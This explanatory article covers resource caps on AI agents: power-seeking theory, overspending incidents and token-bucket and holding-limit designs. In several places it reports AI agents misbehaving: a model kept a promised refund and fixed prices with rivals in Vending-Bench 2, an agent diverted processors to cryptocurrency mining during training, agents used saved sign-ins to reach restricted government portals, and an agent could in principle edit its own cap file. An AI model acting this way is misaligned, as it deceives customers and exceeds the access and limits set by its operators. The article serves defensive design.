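# Caps on the compute, money and other resources that AI agents hold

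## What a resource cap on an AI agent is for

A resource cap is an upper limit on what an AI agent, or a group of agents, may hold or use, such as money or computing time. An AI agent here means a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses those steps itself. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts agents with ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". This means that nobody can predict from an agent's code how much it will use, because the agent chooses its steps as it runs. Operators set caps so that an agent with a fault or an unintended aim cannot gather large resources.

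Suppose that a firm selling laboratory supplies runs twelve agents. One buys stock with a company card. Ten form a research group that compares suppliers and simulates demand on rented servers. The twelfth is a coordinating agent, which hands out tasks and can start further agents when work piles up. The firm is the *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the agents and answers for them. A *unit* is whatever the operator caps as one: a single agent, or a group of agents that share a budget. This firm has three units, since the ten research agents draw on one pot. A *cap* is any upper limit on what a unit may hold or use. The purchasing agent might have a cap of 2,000 dollars a day, and the research group a cap of 50 million tokens for its whole project, a token being the piece of text by which providers of language models count and bill use. (Operators can limit what a unit holds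 at any moment, what it spends in a period, or what it spends in all.)

A cap written in a policy document has no effect without metering and enforcement. *Metering* means measuring and recording what each unit uses, and the *enforcement layer* is the software, hardware or institution that refuses use beyond the cap. The research group could do both with a *gateway*, a service through which all of the agents' requests to models and tools must pass. For the purchasing agent, the card issuer adds up the payments and declines any that would exceed the cap. These are *hard limits*, which block further use. An alert only notifies someone, so the spending continues if that person is asleep.

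### Which resources, and how one becomes another

Tokens, processor time, storage and money are the obvious things to cap. Foster adds deadlines and risk, meaning the probability of an irreversible error, though risk is much harder to measure than a card balance. The number of copies also needs a cap, because a coordinating agent that can start one helper can usually start fifty. Foster points out that these child agents may keep running after their parent stops, each with its own goal, so stopping the parent may not stop the spending. Credentials that open further accounts (passwords, access keys, proofs of identity) use almost no resources themselves, but a new account may come with its own allowance or line of credit, outside every cap the operator has set.

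An agent can convert several of these resources into one another. Money buys tokens and processor time, and processor time can earn money through paid work for outsiders or cryptocurrency mining. So an agent can get around a cap on one resource by using another, unless the operator counts them together. Suppose the research group may spend 100 dollars a day of the firm's money on servers, and finds a way to earn 120 dollars with them. If the cap covers only the firm's money and the group may reinvest its earnings, the amount it can spend grows by a fifth each day and passes 23,000 dollars a day after a month, without breaking the cap. That rate of return is invented and generous, but a smaller positive return has the same effect more slowly. A limit of one million tokens per agent has a similar flaw, because fifty new copies bring fifty million new tokens unless every copy draws on the budget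 that its unit already had.

### Waste and accumulation

Caps guard against two harms that have little in common apart from the remedy.

One purpose of a cap is to limit waste. An agent may get stuck in a loop, or misjudge how much a task needs, and run up a bill for nothing. Foster sketches an agent that watches a cloud deployment, detects an anomaly, and responds by renting more machines and running diagnostic tools. The cost becomes visible only after the budget is gone. Overruns have also been recorded in practice. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) mentions colleagues who used up research budgets at an alarming rate, and an endless discussion among agents that other researchers documented. An agent can waste resources without any unusual motive. The harm is roughly the size of the bill, and it stops when the money runs out.

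The other harm is accumulation, in which a unit gathers resources for aims that nobody gave it. It might build up a balance, keep servers running that no task needs, open accounts or start copies of itself. These resources remain afterwards and increase what the unit can do next. An operator who worries only about bills will track only spending and miss accumulation, which can also look like good management. If the firm's research group earned 20,000 dollars and left the money in an account, it would not set off a spending alert, and the books would show a profit.

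Caps meant to prevent waste can also cause it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen call usage limits a "quick but naïve fix", because an agent that hits its limit halfway through a job has spent tokens on work it doesn't finish. Foster objects that a fixed limit doesn't reflect what the goal is worth, and that an agent that halts abruptly may lose plans and context that were expensive to build up. He would have agents reason about a budget and scale down as it runs low. That seems like a good way to get more from a budget, but it can't replace a hard limit, because an agent stuck in a loop is the least likely to reason well about its budget.

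### The argument that most goals favour gathering resources

The usual argument that an AI agent would accumulate money and other resources, not just waste them, goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008. The plainest version is the transcript of the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which uses the example of a robot that plays chess. The talk defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. It argues that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and that a system whose goal concerns only chess has no reason to care who loses those resources. A later text on Omohundro's website, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), applies the argument to compute and money. The robot needs processing power for its algorithms and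 could use money for chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks would both help it play chess. Philosophers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the general idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to want the same means.

The argument assumes a system with stable goals, consistent preferences, and enough foresight to see how resources would serve those goals. Omohundro defends the assumption of consistent preferences by arguing that inconsistency wastes resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel, so competition and self-revision should push agents towards consistency. Tarsney (2025) uses the same model of a rational agent in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* but doubts that such pressure makes every capable agent fit it.

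Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the idea into mathematics. Their setting is a Markov decision process: a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 fixes how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward possible. They define the power of a state s as

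POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the best total an agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for merely being in s, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

A small case shows what the formula measures. Draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can only stay there, so it collects an average reward of 1/2 per step. An agent that can either stay put or move to one neighbouring state and remain there takes the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. More options, more power. (Three such options would give 3/4 and ten would give 10/11, so each further option adds less.)

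The theorem's proof works by swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes the choice with fewer options best, swapping that side's rewards with those of matching states on the side with more options makes the other choice best. So wherever such a matching exists, at least half of all rearrangements of any reward function favour the choice that keeps more options open. Shutdown leaves no options, so in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that optimal policies accumulate resources when agents weigh the distant future almost as heavily as the present.

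### Whether it describes trained models

The main objection is that a firm's purchasing agent is a trained model that does many things passably, not an optimal policy, and that its training did not pick its goals at random from all possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues concede that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments and that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

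Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reply by narrowing the set of goals to the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was already optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training equally well and lead to the same behaviour until someone moves the coin. Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If it can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, carrying on is the better choice under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training, which is at least nine tenths if there are nine such states. The result assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that this goal was picked at random, with equal chances, from the compatible set, that the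 agent cares a good deal about later rewards, and that the new situation leads to no state that occurred in training. The result again concerns shutdown and has no direct bearing on money or servers.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a resource's usefulness to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent with several values may likewise leave a useful resource alone. He also doubts that counting rearranged reward functions shows anything about a particular agent. If a modeller replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it counts sheep, the same theorem implies that most reward functions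 favour counting sheep. A result that depends on how the modeller draws the diagram is poor evidence about behaviour. This objection also bears on Krakovna and Kramar, who count rearrangements and treat each as equally likely.

Thorstad's main target, though, is the claim that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An operator setting a cap needs only the far weaker premise that some agent will sometimes take more than its task requires. Tarsney takes a position between the two camps. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it often predicts little, because one frequently cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If he is right, small caps have the side benefit of keeping agents out of that position.

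Measurements on recent models give the weaker premise modest support. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports power-seeking by frontier models in 1.82% of tasks and resource acquisition in 0.87%. A language model judged the cases, and human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 flagged cases they checked, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. If the measured rate carried over to a firm's own work, which is far from certain, agents completing a thousand tasks a day would produce eight or nine cases of resource acquisition daily. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, steadily increases such behaviour. In OLMo-3, an open language model, the rate of behaviours such as self-preservation and resource acquisition rose from 25.0% to 46.1% early in that training and then fell to 11.8% by the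 end. This counts against the idea that more optimisation always leads to more of this behaviour. It also means that an operator cannot infer a model's tendency from the kind of training it had, since two versions of one model may differ fourfold.

### Why each unit needs a cap as well as the whole

A single cap on everything the firm's agents spend would protect the firm from ruin, but it would not protect the units from each other. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen relay an anecdote about a student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget. If twenty units share a ceiling of 100,000 dollars a month and have no caps of their own, one faulty unit can spend all of it and halt the other nineteen, and one unit with an unwanted aim can gather the full 100,000. Capping each unit at 8,000 dollars would limit either failure to that amount.

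The firm still needs an overall cap. Twenty caps of 8,000 add up to 160,000, which is more than the firm means to spend, and a shared fault, such as a bad update to the model behind all the units, could make every unit reach its cap on the same day. Units may also pool their resources. If ten of them can pass money to an eleventh, the eleventh's cap has to count money from the other units as well as money from the firm.

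A cap limits the resources an agent can use but does not change its aims. A purchasing agent that favours the wrong supplier will still favour it under a cap of 2,000 dollars a day, and can spend the full amount on it. Foster separates capability from authority on similar grounds: an agent's ability to send an email or spend money does not entitle it to do so for any purpose it likes. A cap restricts only the amount. Some harms require almost no resources, so no cap that leaves the agent able to work will prevent them.

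The bound also holds only while the unit cannot change it. Omohundro warned in his talk that a capable system would treat barriers to self-improvement as problems to solve, and listed ways around them, including using proxy agents to do the forbidden work. A spending cap is a similar barrier. If the firm's coordinating agent can edit the file where the gateway looks up its limits, it can change the research group's limit of 50 million tokens.

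## What has gone wrong when agents held money and compute

Most of the documented overspending by agents comes from ordinary software faults, and the sums are small. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026. They involve 21 frameworks (code libraries for building agents), and each was reported in a public issue tracker on the code-hosting site GitHub. In the case with the largest loss, one user accidentally spent about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because it got stuck repeatedly compressing its own conversation history.

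### How Khan found the cases

Khan started from agent projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and kept those that offered a budget setting or had an issue about runaway costs. Khan then searched these projects for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and ended up with 110 entries. These are the 63 overruns, 28 cases in which a framework's maintainers acknowledged that it had no working way to limit spending, 14 requests for such a feature, and 5 borderline cases.

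A second rater then classified the reports without seeing the first rater's labels. The two agreed closely on the type of report, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The types were fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, remarks by maintainers and feature requests, and 82 of the 110 entries carry one of the two bug labels. Khan reached the figure of 63 by a further grouping that the raters did not score, so it is less certain than the kappa suggests.

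The raters agreed much less about what had caused each problem (kappa 0.44). Khan's largest group, with 27 entries from 12 frameworks, is retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing step and pays for every attempt. Another 22 entries concern poor cost visibility, where the operator can't clearly see what the agent is spending. Delegation fan-out accounts for 11 entries. In these, an agent hands work to several helpers at once, and each helper checks the shared budget before the others' charges have arrived. If $10 remains and five helpers each see enough for an $8 job, together they spend $40. The raters reliably identified only poor cost visibility among these three groups, so the ranking deserves little weight. Operators can still use the list to learn which faults to look for. A less obvious one is a monitoring component that used up to 2 million tokens in a single call while observing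 an agent's work.

Developers often fixed a fault within a day or two of the report, but by then at least one user had paid for it. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before it cost a user money, though a search for complaints about overruns would be unlikely to find such cases.

### Why the catalogue gives no failure rate

Khan chose projects partly because their users had complained about costs. The catalogue therefore shows that overruns recur in many independently written frameworks, but it can't show how often they happen, because nobody has counted the agents that ran without trouble. The yearly totals (18 cases in 2023, 25 in 2024, 52 in 2025 and 15 in the first four months of 2026) can't show this either. The number of people running agents grew over the same years, and Khan declines to read the totals as a trend.

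To check whether the choice of projects had produced the result, Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects, chosen by star count without any cost-related filter, and found candidate cases in 12 of them. This makes it less likely that overruns are peculiar to the original sample. However, one person did the coding, and only about 25 of the 63 candidate cases in this sample (coincidentally the same number as in the main catalogue) had evidence from a full discussion thread.

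Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a different question in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* but found a similar pattern. They collected 861 issue reports from 13 frameworks and judged that 783 described faults in how developers had connected the steps of an agent's work. One of their six categories is workflows that stall or never stop. The two collections are not fully independent, because both draw on the issue trackers of LangGraph and AutoGen.

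The 2,150 dollars is a poor guide to the worst possible loss. Khan's sample leaves out closed commercial platforms, and a company that loses a large sum has little reason to report the loss in a public issue tracker.

### The 47,000-dollar bill

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a much larger bill of 47,000 dollars, which a team's two agents ran up by asking each other for clarification for eleven days. Chen and colleagues also present this bill as a real incident and use it as their main example.

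The story comes from the people who say it happened to them. Ye and Tan cite a November 2025 article on the news site TechStartups, and a blog post by Goryachev describes that article as a report of Teja Kusireddy's account. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the same events to GetOnStack, which ran four agents for market research. GetOnStack was then developing a platform with built-in spending limits, and ZenML notes that the account also serves as a sales pitch for that platform.

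The published weekly costs don't add up to the 47,000 dollars either. According to ZenML, they were 127, 891, 6,240 and 18,400 dollars, which total 25,658 dollars, a little over half of that amount. The eleven days of looping can't explain the gap, because the last two weeks together cost only 24,640 dollars. There may be an innocent explanation, such as charges missing from the weekly figures, but the account as summarised doesn't give one.

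Retellings of the story also differ. In ZenML's summary, one agent asks another for help, the other asks for clarification, and costs rise over four weeks. Chen and colleagues describe a single run and illustrate it with a short program in which an analysing step and a verifying step pass work back and forth forever.

The company is an interested party, and nobody outside it seems to have confirmed the bill. The amount is therefore doubtful, but the loop itself is plausible. Retry loops are common in Khan's catalogue, and Chen and colleagues cite a case in which Devin, a coding agent, looped for more than a day on a deployment task that it couldn't complete.

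The loop would also have been easy to stop. Ye and Tan compared eight major agent frameworks and found that all of them let developers set a maximum number of iterations. ZenML concludes that existing tools and ordinary engineering practice could have dealt with many of the problems in the account. A hard limit of 100 dollars a day would have kept the cost of eleven days of looping to 1,100 dollars, whatever the agents said to each other.

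### How far to trust incident reports

Errors in incident reports are common, though most are minor. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) checked 253 reported agent incidents against the most detailed source available for each. It confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

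Confirmation has a limited meaning here because a victim's own account counted as a source in the check, so the 47,000-dollar bill could pass a similar check.

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, in 108 versions, each with a matching control that lacked only the supposed cause. For instance, when Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025, the reported cause was that the tests and the live site shared a database. The rebuilt incident kept the shared database, while the control gave the tests a temporary one. Agents based on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs of the rebuilt incidents, depending on the model, compared with at most 1% of runs of the controls.

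These incidents include many kinds of harm besides spending, but their causes are still relevant. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agents were doing what their task asked and missed an ordinary hazard. The typical overrun in Khan's catalogue also starts with an assigned task.

### Agents in charge of a shop

The best evidence on how an agent manages money when that is its job comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, and from its joint experiment with Anthropic. Bug reports contain little information about this.

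In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic described how its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model did not take up a customer's offer of 100 dollars for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost 15 dollars online. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

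With newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money in the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It approved requests for lenient financial treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and the two agents sometimes chatted through the night about unrelated matters. Also that December, *Wall Street Journal* journalists testing a version of the shop in their newsroom persuaded the agent to give away its stock, and the shop lost hundreds of dollars.

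Companies staffed by agents can also waste effort in less expensive ways. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes how the agents that journalist Evan Ratliff used to staff a company needed 12 meetings to come up with a logo.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the shop, which allows many trials without real losses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave each model 500 simulated dollars and a vending machine that cost 2 dollars a day to run. The best model finished with about 2,200 dollars on average, well ahead of the one human who tried the task. But even the strongest models had runs that collapsed. For example, a model would misread a delivery date, conclude that the business had failed, and never recover. These runs are the ones that matter for a cap, and they can't be seen in an average.

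A later version, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a full year. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned the starting 500 dollars into about 8,000 on average. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it used some methods that would be unacceptable in a real shop. It promised a refund and then kept the money, and in a version with several competing shops it agreed prices with its rivals.

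These results mean that a spending cap has to account for the money an agent earns as well as the money it is given. The shopkeeper of early 2025 lost money, so its holdings shrank, and the operator could lose no more than the starting capital. An agent that multiplies its money sixteenfold in a year could hold far more than the operator gave it, even if nobody adds to its budget. The market in Vending-Bench 2 is simulated, so the rate of return does not predict what an agent would earn in a real business.

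### Evidence of accumulation

Agents in Vending-Bench 2 were told to build a large balance, so the large balances they reached are not evidence that agents gather resources for aims nobody gave them. The withheld refund is closer to such evidence, because the model kept money it had promised to refund, but that money still counted towards the score it had been told to maximise.

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024), groups of language-model agents fished from a simulated lake whose stock recovered only if enough fish remained. Most of the models tested took too much and emptied the lake, and even the best sustained it in little more than half of the trials. This is a reason to limit how much each agent can take from a shared pool. It is weaker evidence that agents hoard, because they may overfish simply by failing to work out the consequences, and models from 2024 are a poor guide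 to current ones.

Tests that look directly for unassigned resource gathering, such as *SysAdmin*, find it in fewer than one task in a hundred.

The clearest account from outside such tests is *Let It Flow*, a December 2025 technical report by researchers affiliated with Alibaba. It describes an agent that, during training, diverted some of its processors to mining cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do.

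Other incidents that look like accumulation may have a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that got into health portals run by the Australian government, including one with Medicare statistics, which led to an official investigation in September 2026. When they rebuilt that incident, agents based on five different models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, using a sign-in saved in the browser. None did so in the 30 control runs. The agents seem to have used whatever access was available while they worked on their task, which doesn't require a general desire for more resources. Operators should still worry about this behavior, because a saved sign-in to a billing account would be just as easy to use.

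The evidence that agents waste resources is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they accumulate them. Dozens of cases of waste come from independent projects, many with an identified fault and a fix, and real shops have lost money. The evidence for accumulation consists of low rates in tests, simulations that allow other explanations, and one developer's report about a model in training. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a deployed agent building up money or servers for its own ends.

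This difference may partly come from how people notice problems. Someone complains when a wasteful agent runs up a bill, but an agent that quietly kept its earnings would give nobody cause to complain. The lack of known cases of agents keeping earnings is some reassurance about the agents in use so far, but much less about agents whose holdings nobody records.

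## Choosing between limits on holdings, spending rate and total spending

The choice between capping an AI agent's holdings, spending rate and total spending depends on which harm the operator wants to prevent, because an agent can obey one kind of cap and still do something that another would have stopped.

A *holding limit* applies to possession. If S(t) is what the unit holds at time t, then at every moment

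S(t) ≤ H

A *spending-rate limit* applies to what the unit spends in a period. Its most careful version covers every possible interval, whenever it starts and however long it lasts. If t now stands for the length of the interval,

spending in the interval ≤ b + rt

Here r is the rate at which the unit's allowance refills, such as $100 a day, and b is the burst, the most the unit can spend at one go. A *cumulative budget* covers a whole task or lifetime and never refills:

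total spending ≤ B

An agent's holdings equal what it started with plus what it has received, minus what it has spent and what the operator has taken back. A holding limit caps this balance, while limits on spending rate or total spending restrict only what the agent spends.

### The token-bucket rule

The expression b + rt comes from computer networking, where engineers call the rule behind it a *token bucket*. *Controlled-Load Network* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard, uses it to define how much data a sender may transmit. Each token is a permit, unrelated to the pieces of text that language-model providers bill for. For a unit that spends money, a token can stand for permission to spend one dollar.

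The enforcement layer keeps a count of the permits in an imaginary bucket. The count starts at b and rises at the steady rate r whenever it is below b. The unit loses any permits that would take the count above b. When the unit asks to make a payment, the enforcement layer checks whether the count is at least the price. If it is, the layer subtracts the price and lets the payment through. Otherwise the payment has to wait or fail.

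If b = $50 and r = $100 a day, the bucket refills at about $4.17 an hour. A unit that spends $50 at 9 a.m. empties the bucket. By noon the bucket holds $12.50, so a $20 payment would fail, but it would succeed by 2 p.m. If the unit spends nothing more, the bucket is full again at 9 p.m. A unit that spends nothing for a week can still spend only $50 at once when the week ends.

The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* formally proves that the rule keeps spending within b + rt. The bucket holds at most b at the start of any interval, and at most rt flows in during the interval. The unit can use only permission that has been in the bucket, so it spends at most b + rt.

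Spending in a single day can exceed r. With these numbers, the unit can spend $150 in a day if the bucket is full in the morning. An operator who wants to limit spending to $100 in any 24 hours has to choose b and r so that they add up to $100, for example a burst of $20 and a refill of $80 a day. The burst also limits the size of a single purchase. With a $50 bucket, the unit can never buy a $60 item, however long it waits, so somebody else has to buy it or raise the limit.

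The textbook lists three ways to handle a request that exceeds the limit: delay it, drop it, or mark it and let it through. For a payment, that means queueing it, refusing it, or making it and notifying someone. Only queueing and refusal are hard limits. Refusal is usually the simpler choice, because queueing requires storing the waiting requests, and a purchase that made sense on Monday may no longer make sense when it clears on Wednesday.

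An operator can also run two buckets side by side and approve a payment only if both hold enough to cover it. Suppose one bucket holds up to $50 and refills at $20 an hour, the other holds up to $300 and refills at $100 a day, and both start full. If the agent spends as fast as it can, the $50 bucket limits its spending for roughly the first sixteen hours, and the $300 bucket limits it after that. The agent can spend heavily for an afternoon, but over a month it can't average much more than $100 a day.

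The limits of separate units add up. Ten units that each have b = $50 and r = $100 a day can together spend $500 at once and $1,000 a day after that. According to the textbook, the full combined burst occurs only if every sender uses its burst at the same instant. Agents that share a model also share its faults, so simultaneous bursts among them may not be so unlikely.

### Fixed and rolling windows

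Commercial tools often state a spending-rate limit as an amount per day, week or month. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which passes requests from a company's software to model providers, offers dollar limits over two kinds of period (Cloudflare, 2026). A *fixed window* resets at a set time, such as midnight, Monday or the first of the month. A *rolling window* covers the most recent period of a set length, so a daily limit always applies to the previous 24 hours.

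A fixed window lets an agent spend twice its cap in the minutes around the reset. If the laboratory-supplies firm's purchasing agent has a cap of $2,000 a day that resets at midnight, it can spend $2,000 at 11:58 p.m. and another $2,000 at 12:02 a.m. That is $4,000 in four minutes, and the records for both days look normal. The amount is larger when a longer window has a larger cap. A cap of $60,000 a month allows $120,000 within a few minutes around the first of the month.

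A rolling window closes this gap because the late-evening payment still counts after midnight. But the unit can still spend its whole allowance at once, so under a rolling cap of $2,000 a day, one mistaken order can use the full $2,000. The token bucket lets the operator set the burst size separately from the refill rate. It also requires less bookkeeping, because the enforcement layer stores only the current count and the time of the last update, while an exact rolling window needs the time and amount of every recent payment.

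Fixed windows are still convenient because they match invoices and monthly accounts. An operator can keep them by putting a short window inside a long one. Circle, which issues the dollar-pegged coin USDC, requires customers who set their own limits on transfers from an agent's wallet to specify amounts per transaction, per day, per week and per month, none larger than the next. The daily cap then limits how much of two months' allowances an agent can spend around the monthly reset.

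Cloudflare's gateway blocks further requests by default once a unit reaches its limit, but customers can have it switch to another model instead so that people aren't interrupted. If the other model also costs money, the bill keeps growing, and the operator needs a second limit for that model.

### What each limit leaves open

A limit on how fast an agent spends does not limit how much it holds. Suppose an agent earns $300 a day by selling market summaries and may spend up to $100 a day. If it spends the full $100 every day, it will hold $18,000 after 90 days. It will have broken no rule, and its spending log will show no attempt to exceed the limit. If it spends nothing, it will hold $27,000. Circle's default limit also allows a balance to grow this way. A wallet with no custom limit may transfer up to 100 USDC a month, so if it took in $300 a day, it would gain about $8,900 in a 30-day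 month.

The $18,000 is harmless as long as the spending limit of $100 a day works. But if a software fault disabled that limit, or someone carelessly raised it, the agent could spend the whole balance at once.

A holding limit of $500 with a daily sweep, an automatic transfer of anything above the limit, prevents the build-up. The unit gains $200 a day, so it has $600 at the end of the third day and the sweep takes $100. Every later sweep takes $200. After 90 days the operator has collected $17,500 and the unit holds $500. The balance can still exceed the limit between sweeps. For example, a unit that begins the day with $500 and receives $300 before spending anything holds $800. Keeping S(t) below $500 at all times would require checking each incoming payment.

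The holding limit alone does little to restrict the money that passes through the unit. Another agent could send the unit $10,000 in the morning, the unit could pay it to a stranger in the afternoon, and the balance would look normal at the evening sweep. More frequent sweeps don't solve this, because a unit that never holds more than $500 can still receive and spend $500 twenty times in a day.

With a spending-rate limit, the amount at risk depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. Suppose a token bucket holds up to $50 (b) and refills at $100 a day (r). If a problem takes three days to detect, the agent can spend 50 + 3 × 100 = $350. A rolling window of $100 a day would allow $300 over the same period, and a fixed daily window would allow $400, because three days can touch four calendar dates. Late discovery makes a much larger difference than the choice between these limits. If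 nobody notices for a year, the token bucket allows $36,550.

A cumulative budget limits the total spent even if nobody notices a fault. If B = $2,000 and the unit spends at the full rate, the budget runs out when 50 + 100t = 2,000, which is after 19.5 days. Without a spending-rate limit, though, a faulty unit could spend the same $2,000 in its first minute, before anyone can react.

A cumulative budget also stops useful work along with harmful work. It suits a task with a natural end, like the firm's research project with its 50 million tokens, but works badly for a trading business. An agent that buys stock for $100 and sells it for $130 uses up a $2,000 budget after twenty such trades, even though it has made $600. If the operator lets income refill the budget, the agent can keep trading, but the budget no longer limits total spending.

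With all three limits in place, the unit in the example can spend at most $50 at once, $350 before someone notices on the third day and $2,000 in all, while the sweep reduces its balance to $500 each evening. If it keeps earning after its budget runs out, it will have earned $27,000 by day 90, of which it will have spent $2,000 and kept $500. The operator will have collected the other $24,500.

### What happens to the excess

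An operator who sets a holding limit also has to decide what happens when an incoming transfer would push the holder over it. The enforcement layer can refuse the transfer, move the excess elsewhere, or leave the excess in place until someone forces the holder to return it.

Refusal is the strictest option and the only one that keeps the unit below H without moving anything afterwards, but it burdens outsiders. For example, a customer's payment to the firm's agent for an order fails because of an internal limit that the customer knows nothing about.

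A sweep avoids this. The best-known current design for one is part of the digital euro, electronic central-bank money that the European Central Bank is preparing. Chambers' *The establishment of a digital euro another step forward* explains that the central bank would set holding limits, under an overall ceiling, to stop deposits from draining out of commercial banks, and that companies may face stricter limits than individuals.

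Vixio's *Digital Euro Legislative Push Gains Pace, Despite Holding Limit Debate* describes a mechanism with two parts. The "waterfall" moves any incoming money above the holding limit to the user's linked bank account. The "reverse waterfall" draws money from that account when a payment exceeds the user's digital balance. If the limit is €3,000 and a user with €2,900 receives €500, the balance rises to €3,000 and the other €400 goes to the bank account. The user can then make a €3,500 payment, with €500 of it drawn from the bank account. Both parts work only if the user has authorised them.

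The €3,000 is only an example, but not an arbitrary one. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Digitale euro*, a partisan Dutch article, reports that Burkhard Balz of Germany's Bundesbank described the figure as under discussion. F-News' *Digitaler Euro im Eiltempo* reported in November 2026 that negotiators had not yet fixed an amount. They also have to agree on who sets it. Agence Europe's *MEPs set to take position on digital euro regulatory framework* says that under the European Parliament's draft compromise, the European Commission would set the overall limit later, on the central bank's recommendation. A pilot should start in the second half of 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed*, so nobody yet knows how well the waterfall works with real users.

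An operator can copy the waterfall but should be wary of the reverse waterfall. European legislators want people to be able to pay for things regardless of the limit, because it exists to protect banks, whereas an operator wants the limit to restrict the agent. If a unit with a $500 holding limit can automatically draw on the firm's main account whenever it falls short, it can spend everything in that account. Any top-up therefore needs its own spending-rate limit or cumulative budget.

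Companies have long used a stricter kind of sweep, the *zero-balance account*, to keep their departments' idle cash in one place. A department receives and pays out money during the day. At the end of the day, the bank moves any surplus to the company's master account or covers any shortfall from it, so the department starts the next morning with a balance of zero. For an agent, this amounts to an overnight holding limit of zero, so it can't keep its earnings for more than a day. The arrangement has the same weakness as the reverse waterfall, because the master account pays for whatever the agent spent. It also doesn't limit what the agent holds or spends during the day.

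For a sweep to work, the operator must fix its destination, because a unit that can change it can sweep its earnings into an account of its own. The sweep must also not count as spending. If it did, a unit with $18,000 and a spending limit of $100 a day would need 175 days to get down to $500, and if it still received $300 a day, its balance would never fall that far.

Forced return, in which the operator discovers the excess and takes it back, is the weakest of the three options because the unit can use the resources in the meantime and the operator can recover only what the unit hasn't spent. For some resources it is the only option, because they aren't held in an account that a bank can empty automatically.

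### Why the Bank of England dropped its holding limits

The Bank of England's *Sterling-denominated systemic stablecoins* (2026) contains the most detailed recent case against holding limits. A stablecoin is a coin whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, here one pound, and the rules concern stablecoins that many people use for payments. The Bank fears that money could move from bank deposits into these coins so fast that banks would have to cut their lending. In November 2025 it proposed limiting holdings of any one coin to £20,000 per person and £10 million per business, with exemptions for businesses that needed more.

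In June 2026 the Bank dropped both limits and the exemptions from them. It now plans a temporary £40 billion ceiling on the total amount of each coin that can be issued, which it expects to protect lending about as well as the limits would have. People and businesses could hold and spend as much as they liked within that total.

Enforcement was the main reason. Companies that responded to the proposal argued that a limit on each holder would require purpose-built smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), coordination among several firms, or new digital identity systems that would raise privacy problems. They also doubted that the exemptions for businesses would work, and saw little sense in building all this for a temporary rule. The digital euro faces a similar difficulty. Vixio notes that the digital euro's limits imply a system that lets payment providers see a user's holdings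 at other providers, because otherwise a person could open several accounts and fill each one to the limit.

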